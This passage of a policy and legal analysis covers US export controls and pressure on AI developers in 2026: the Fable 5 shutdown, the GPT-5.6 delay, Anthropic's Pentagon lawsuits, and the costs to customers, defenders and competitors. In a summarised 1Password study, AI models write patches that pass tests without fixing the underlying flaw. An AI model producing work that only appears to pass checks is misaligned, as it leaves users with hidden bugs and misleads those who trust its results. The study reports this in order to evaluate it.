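The government would answer that its letter restricted only foreigners, and that foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. On that view, Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic chose to shut it off for everyone. But Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that taking the models offline was the goal. A court that believed that account could conclude that the government intended American users to lose access.

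### Requests and threats

Officials made only a request about GPT-5.6, two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline because of the government's letter. This raises the question of whether a request can violate the First Amendment.

The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that informal government pressure can violate the First Amendment. A Rhode Island commission on youth morality had sent a book distributor lists of publications it found objectionable, reminding him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The court found that the commission was in practice censoring publications without the protections a trial would have given.

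In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's top insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. She allegedly told one insurer that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not threaten government action to punish or suppress speech. Four considerations help courts distinguish persuasion from such threats, and the evidence about GPT-5.6 is mixed on each.

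| Consideration | Evidence of a threat | Evidence of a genuine request |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' words | One said in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration | OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary |
| Their power over the company | The Commerce Department had just taken two of a competitor's products offline | The two White House offices that made the request don't issue export licences |
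| How the company understood them | Altman reportedly told staff that each customer needed the government's approval | OpenAI had started cooperating before Anthropic's shutdown |
| Mention of consequences | In July the head of BIS told Congress that his agency had tools to limit models | Nobody has reported a threat to OpenAI before the launch |

A court could reasonably find that officials put pressure on OpenAI. The White House offices' lack of licensing power wouldn't matter much, since the Rhode Island commission couldn't ban books either. OpenAI would have more trouble showing that officials were trying to suppress speech, because they were worried about hacking and there is no evidence that they disliked anything OpenAI had said or its model had produced. The claim would therefore depend on whether releasing a model is itself expression.

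Customers who sued over the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 would also have difficulty showing that government pressure caused it, because OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a cautious launch. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts.

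### The government as a customer

The government can also pressure developers through its purchasing. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the June 2 order doesn't specify what happens to a developer that declines the voluntary review. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that agencies could use their contracts to penalize developers that decline. An agency might score bidders higher if their models had been reviewed, and later exclude all others.

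Agencies have already used contracts this way for another AI policy. The Energy Department requires companies to comply with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles to win contracts and get paid, and its contractors must impose the same terms on their subcontractors. A developer that never deals with the government could therefore have to meet these terms because one of its customers is a contractor. Tillipman adds that a losing bidder could challenge the visible terms of a contract, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them.

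The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator because it can generally choose what to buy, but it may not use its contracts to punish a supplier for speaking on public issues. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is largely about whether officials did that.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The dispute over "all lawful uses" of Claude began in late 2025. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on wartime supply, to compel it to provide Claude without limits.

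Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic later estimated that these measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

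#### A finding of retaliation in California

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without that criticism.

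Lin relied heavily on a four-page Pentagon memo in which officials complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years while praising Claude and granting the company a security clearance. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. The government argued that the case concerned only a contract, but Lin cited *Vullo* in holding that the government can violate the First Amendment by acting against a company's business relationships.

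She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond first. The memo suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Given the chance, the company could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

#### A defeat in Washington

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one the opposite way on the second label, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation". The court also held that the Pentagon could hear from Anthropic after excluding it because of the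 need to act quickly.

The two rulings concern different labels and draw different conclusions about why officials acted. Hegseth set his deadline before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the view that the contract term mattered. But a disagreement over two contract terms doesn't explain why he tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, fits those broader measures better.

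Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought the 2018 law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

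For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was also likely to fight Judge Lin's decision, according to Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

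#### What the rulings mean for the June letter

Lin's finding of retaliation covers what the government did in February and March, and doesn't show that Lutnick had the same motive in June. Trump and Hegseth publicly attacked Anthropic's politics when they announced their measures, whereas the reported passages of Lutnick's letter concern foreign military intelligence. Amazon's report also gave the government a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's opinions.

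A due process claim over the June letter would depend largely on urgency. The government could argue that it had no time for a hearing about Fable 5, because the public was already using the model and there was a known way around its safeguards. That argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use. Anthropic would also have to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects, and courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with other countries.

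### What a court could review

A company that challenges a federal agency usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary, poorly explained or contrary to law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's export-control work from that review. Anthropic won part of its California case by showing that the Pentagon's decision was arbitrary and broke the law on supply chain risks. It couldn't have used the Administrative Procedure Act in the same way against the June letter.

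Constitutional claims remain possible. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its American wind farms, and the law barred courts from reviewing the order itself. The D.C. Circuit still heard a due process claim, and held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. On that reasoning, Anthropic could have asked for the unclassified facts behind Lutnick's letter, but a court might then have let him reissue the letter.

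A company can also argue that officials acted entirely beyond the power Congress gave them. Such claims rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court repeated an earlier description of them as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". A textile company from Xinjiang made this argument after the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the company hadn't shown that the department had violated a clear limit on its power. Anthropic probably had the better reading of the rules on whether ordinary use of a model is an export, but it could still have lost under this test if the judges found the rules unclear.

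The only known suit over the June actions comes from Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that argued the government had exceeded its export powers. Courts normally dismiss a case once the government withdraws the disputed order. Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government removed him from it, because officials hadn't shown that they wouldn't put him back.

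#### Why a company might negotiate anyway

Anthropic had the money and the lawyers to challenge the June letter, and it was already fighting the government in two courts. But Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and litigation might not have restored it any sooner. Judge Lin issued a temporary order against the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse a similar request and 200 days to decide the case, even on an accelerated schedule.

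A court victory also wouldn't have secured the government's cooperation over future models, which Anthropic needed next. Leading developers may even gain from a private arrangement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that large companies with good access to officials can help write the rules and use them to keep smaller competitors out.

#### The position of an accused hacker

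Someone charged with breaking into a computer has much stronger protections. Prosecutors have to state which law they say the defendant broke and how, disclose evidence that helps the defence, and prove the charge to a jury. They can ask a judge to hold the defendant in jail before trial, but the defendant can contest the request. Secret evidence is a problem in criminal cases too, and Mark and Scher note that the government sometimes avoids prosecuting leaks because a trial could reveal more secrets. When prosecutors can't use the evidence they need, the defendant may go free, whereas Anthropic's models went offline without the government publishing any evidence.

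Under export law, the Commerce Department must offer a company a formal hearing before fining it for an illegal export, but it didn't have to offer Anthropic one before imposing the licence requirement. If Anthropic had ignored the letter and faced criminal charges, prosecutors would have had to prove that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 was an export at all. Its executives would have had to risk up to 20 years in prison to get that trial.

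## Effects on developers, customers and foreign competitors

Anthropic and its customers lost two products before any court could consider whether the June letter was lawful. The affected groups are easier to identify than the size of their losses, because few companies have published figures and critics made many of the strongest claims in June, when nobody knew how long the models would stay offline.

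### What Anthropic and OpenAI lost

The export controls lasted 18 days. When they ended, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to add Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

Anthropic mainly lost the new business that Fable 5 would have brought in during the 18 days it was offline. Customers had been able to use the model for only three days, so nearly all of Anthropic's existing revenue came from models that stayed online. That revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, when Fable 5 launched, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

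Anthropic described its business risks in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Reuters had seen the prospectus earlier that month. According to its report, carried in Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic listed the June controls as something that could happen again and damage its reputation. Anthropic also warned of "material revenue losses", but in reference to the February ban on federal use and the Pentagon's supply-chain label. The report gives no figure for sales lost in June.

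Later results are also inconclusive. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. He considers this growth slow by the company's standards and suggests several causes, including strong competition, unpopular models and the season, but not the June shutdown. Because the shutdown fell entirely in the previous quarter, any sales lost in June would make the later growth look better. Customers who left for good would lower the later figure, but nobody has published a count of them.

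One of the causes Mowshowitz suggests is a safeguard, Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged in June that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It had adopted the policy before the government intervened, and in the month before launch it had also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Anthropic would therefore have faced some of the cost of releasing a powerful model safely even without the June letter.

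The Pentagon dispute probably cost Anthropic more than the June controls did. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

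OpenAI lost less because it could still sell GPT-5.5 to everyone during the 13 days it had to limit GPT-5.6 to selected customers. When it announced the public launch, it was already expanding the preview to other countries, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. No public estimate of its lost revenue exists.

Some of the June predictions now look too pessimistic. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released more capable models, although officials aren't known to have applied the same standard to any of those models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggested that the threat of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic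 filed for the listing anyway, but investors may still pay less for a company whose main products the government can switch off.

### Screening people by nationality

Anthropic shut out all users, so it didn't have to sort them by nationality. Keeping the models available to Americans would have required it to identify every "foreign person", a term that, under the definition Harvard Law Review describes, covers companies incorporated abroad as well as individuals. A Canadian with permanent residence in the United States could then have used Fable 5, but a Canadian on a work visa could not have. An email address or a computer's location doesn't distinguish the two.

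Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that, by some accounts, Anthropic also had to suspend its own use of the models because foreign employees might use them. If so, the letter slowed research as well as sales.

Customers might have had to screen people too. Greenberg Traurig warned that customers' controls might need to cover contractors, affiliates and any software that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. For example, a New York bank might build Fable 5 into its system for handling software faults. When an engineer in Toronto reports a fault, the system sends the report to Fable 5 and returns the answer to Toronto. The engineer never opens Fable 5, but if access counts as an export, the bank may still have made an export. To prevent this, the bank would have to attach the user's nationality to every request.

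The law firm Steptoe pointed out that global firms might have to decide which lawyers could use which tools by citizenship instead of by role. But customers had little to screen in June because nobody could use Fable 5. The model's return did not depend on such checks either. Anthropic's announcement describes a new classifier and access for users worldwide, although SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* attributes the return to a "nationality-verification regime". Screening would become expensive if the government imposed similar controls for longer and a developer tried to keep serving Americans.

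### Whether a secret review favours large companies

The leading companies have seen the August framework and can plan for it, while most smaller and open-source developers can't. According to Stan, the coalition that asked the White House to publish the framework argued that secrecy entrenches the largest labs.

The government helps choose the trusted partners who get early access, and Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that this makes participation "a competitive asset". A company that has been through several reviews may also have an advantage over one entering its first, because it will know more about what officials want.

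Some open-source developers don't know whether they could submit a model for government review, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A hospital, for example, might buy only models that officials have reviewed. A developer that can't enter the review could then lose the contract, however safe its model is.

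The counterargument is that only the largest firms face delay. The framework covers only top-tier closed models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). An exempt company can release a model as soon as it is ready, which helps it catch up. In June the government held back only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the two companies supposedly favoured by the system bore its most visible burdens.

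A review may also disrupt large companies' internal work. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model, which Nolan took to mean that a developer's own staff might be unable to use it freely for up to 30 days. That matters to companies that use their newest models to build the next ones, which Mowshowitz describes as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

A small company whose models are well behind the frontier probably benefits from the exemption. One that is about to launch its first frontier model, and wants to keep the weights private, could face the same wait as OpenAI with much less information. If it has enough cash for 12 months and nothing else to sell, a 30-day review uses about a twelfth of that cash before the model earns anything. Anthropic, by contrast, still had Opus 4.8 to sell when Fable 5 was offline.

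There is good evidence of unequal information, but much less evidence that it has changed who wins customers. Nobody has published sales data showing buyers moving to reviewed models, and no small American developer is known to have abandoned a release because of the framework.

### Foreign competitors

Chinese companies have no reason to take part in a voluntary American review. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said that the framework depends on developers wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

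The exemption for open models gives Chinese labs little new legal freedom. It mainly affects American developers of open models, who can compete with Chinese developers without waiting for a review. But many of the best open models are Chinese, as Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out, so a policy that makes open models more attractive also helps Chinese companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought it could give them a "boost".

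Officials have also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Another option is to use the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to bar Americans from using the models without a licence. These measures would restrict American customers, but a company in Brazil could still download the weights. They might protect American systems from a compromised model without slowing Chinese developers' research.

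American companies have warned that stricter US rules would let foreign competitors grow faster. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes such a warning. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 17, David Sacks wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". Anthropic and Sacks both had an interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells models that the government might restrict and Sacks is a technology investor.

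#### What a 30-day wait does to a lead

In July AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. Suppose an American developer has a four-month lead, or 120 days, over a competitor. If a review delays its release by 30 days and the competitor keeps working, the developer will have the market to itself for 90 days instead of 120, losing a quarter of its lead.

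This result depends on the developer gaining nothing from the wait. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions.

| Situation | Lead without review | Lead with review | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month lead, nothing gained from the wait | 120 days | 90 days | 25% |
| Seven-month lead, nothing gained from the wait | 210 days | 180 days | 14% |
| Four-month lead, but the developer needs 20 of the 30 days for its own final tests | 120 days | 110 days | 8% |
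| Four-month lead, but the wait also delays the competitor by 15 days | 120 days | 105 days | 13% |

In the last row, the competitor partly depends on the American model. If it trains on that model's answers, it can't start that training until the model is available, so delaying the release also delays the copy. A competitor that relied entirely on such copying would lose as much time as the developer, so the review wouldn't shorten the developer's lead.

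The losses also don't simply add up over several releases. If the developer trains its next model during each review, the fourth model reaches customers 30 days late, not 120. The developer's lead in research ability may not shrink either, because it still has the better model. The loss grows if the review keeps the developer's researchers from using that model. If this made them 20% slower for 30 days, they would lose another six days of work.

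Fable 5's shutdown shows how much a short interruption can matter in a fast market. Fable 5 launched 38 days before the Chinese model Kimi K3 but was available for only about 19 of them. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described Kimi K3 as having "largely caught up" with Fable and GPT-5.6. If that comparison is right, Fable 5 was unavailable for about half the time before a Chinese competitor came close. However, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models in hacking ability, so Anthropic kept a longer lead in the area that worried officials.

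### What cyber defenders gained and lost

The best public count of what defenders have achieved with early access comes from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. He found that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, had led to 217 fixed flaws in seven months, although participants had reported thousands (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

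At an even pace of about one fix a day, defenders would have fixed roughly 60 flaws in the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. A single fix in a widely used operating system can protect millions of machines, so 60 fixes could still be valuable. The count may be too low if companies repaired their own online services without announcing it. But this pace suggests that finding flaws was no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic's own decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April, not the June controls, deserves credit for these early fixes.

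#### Why fixes lag behind discoveries

AI can both find software flaws and write patches for them, but it is less reliable at writing patches. In Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, researchers at the security company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws. They varied the instructions and how freely the models could work. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved.

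Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide existing flaws or add new ones than to fix known flaws. The study covered only six difficult flaws, which can't represent all software, and newer models may do better. But if skilled engineers have to check each patch, a few extra weeks with a better model may help developers find more flaws without fixing many more.

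#### The government's clearinghouse

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on July 14 under the June executive order. It is meant to combine findings from government and industry, decide which flaws are most urgent and coordinate repairs. It can't order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive reports of unfixed flaws, which would be very useful to attackers if leaked.

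*White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that analysts immediately asked whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed as well as found. A month later, experts said in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Garrity's figures suggest why such prioritisation would help, since a security team facing thousands of reports needs to know which few matter most.

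The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is a plausible benefit of the June order, but there are no known public figures on how many flaws it has helped to fix. To measure the benefit, the government would need to publish figures that separate the repairs Gold Eagle caused or sped up from those that companies would have made anyway.

#### The tool defenders lost

The June letter took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. Approved US organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and international partners waited longer. The loss probably delayed fewer fixes than it otherwise would have, because defenders already had a backlog of reported flaws to work on, and partners who still had Mythos Preview, which the letter didn't cover, could keep using it.

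Fable 5's shutdown probably did less direct harm to security work than to ordinary software development, because the model's filters already blocked many cybersecurity requests.

#### Who chooses the trusted partners

Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which organisations got their restricted models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was taking over that choice. One CNBC source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access to new models, which left the future of the companies' own programmes in doubt. The White House again denied that it approves releases.

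Later events only partly support CNBC's sources, since Anthropic was still running its own application process for Mythos 5.2 in November.

The choice of who gets access to a restricted model affects competition among customers as well as security. A large bank with access can find flaws in its systems weeks before a smaller bank that uses similar software. The smaller bank may get the resulting patch, but it can't use the model on its own code. A government might give priority to organisations whose repairs protect many others, such as the maintainers of common open-source software. A developer has some reason to prefer its biggest customers. Neither governments nor developers have published enough about their choices for outsiders to tell how they weigh these interests.

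### Customers cut off without warning

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that builds tools for lawyers, sued the US government over the shutdown. It said it had "instantaneously" lost the tool at the centre of its development and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that AI moves too fast for a company to recover lost ground.

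These are one company's claims in a lawsuit, and the company needed to show serious harm to get quick relief from a court. Legion had access to Fable 5 for three days at most, and Anthropic's older models remained available. But a developer that had rebuilt its product around Fable 5 might have had to undo that work, even though it had broken no rule and nobody had accused it of misusing the model.

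#### Britain and Europe

British security experts saw the shutdown as a warning about dependence. Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the compliance company IO, told SC Media UK that many businesses rely on models from a small number of providers, and that few had tested what would happen if one disappeared. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, contrasted the June letter with controls on computer chips, which usually set out restrictions in advance so that companies can write contracts around them.

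Companies are usually advised to have a second model ready, which protects them if one provider's computers fail but not necessarily if the US government intervenes. A British firm that moved from Fable 5 to OpenAI in June would have found two weeks later that OpenAI's newest models were also restricted at the government's request. A backup from a European developer, or an open-weight model on the firm's own machines, would be harder for the US government to withdraw. It might also be less capable, and the firm would have to maintain and secure it itself.

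Foreign governments also had reason to worry, because the letter required a licence for every foreign user. A hospital in Manchester or Munich faced much the same restriction as a company in Moscow. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security. AISI, the British government's testing institute, was not shut out for long. It tested the unfiltered Mythos 5 in July, while some of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for that model.

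The British government was also moving to use more frontier AI in defence. SC Media UK linked the restrictions to Cyber Shield, a National Cyber Security Centre project that uses such models to attack and defend systems in exercises. A country that builds its defences around American models has to consider what happens if it loses access to them during a crisis. Reddy, writing from an Indian perspective, also thought the June interventions would strengthen the case for national control over AI.

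It is too early to tell whether foreign customers have left American companies. Replacing a model can take months, and a firm might do so because of price or quality rather than the restrictions. The reported comments show that security leaders see a new risk, but not that they have moved their spending.

### Who pays under other kinds of rule

Restrictions on releases affect customers immediately. Standing duties and liability put more of the initial cost on developers.

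| Kind of rule | Who pays first | When | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on a release | The developer and its customers | As soon as it takes effect | They lose the model or wait for it |
| Standing duties | Mainly large developers | Every year | They keep the model but may pay slightly more |
| Liability | Victims, then any company a court holds responsible | After harm | They usually keep the model |

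No company has published the cost of meeting its standing duties. If the cost were $20 million a year, Anthropic could cover it in less than three hours at its July-to-September rate of earning about $183 million a day. A company with annual revenue of just over $500 million would spend nearly 4% of that revenue. These laws could therefore be a greater burden for the smallest companies they fully cover, although most start-ups fall below the threshold.

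The same figures show why the state penalties may not deter the largest companies. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so it grows with the company and is much harder to treat as an ordinary expense.

Under liability rules, a developer whose model causes no harm pays little beyond legal advice and insurance. Victims bear the loss first and may wait years for compensation. Lawsuits can also delay products, as when OpenAI paused some training after Florida asked a judge to restrict its new models.

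Insurance could spread the cost of a disaster, but according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If neither the developer nor its insurers can pay, victims and taxpayers bear the remaining losses. Restricting a model's release might prevent those losses, but it would also burden Legion and other customers who had done nothing wrong.
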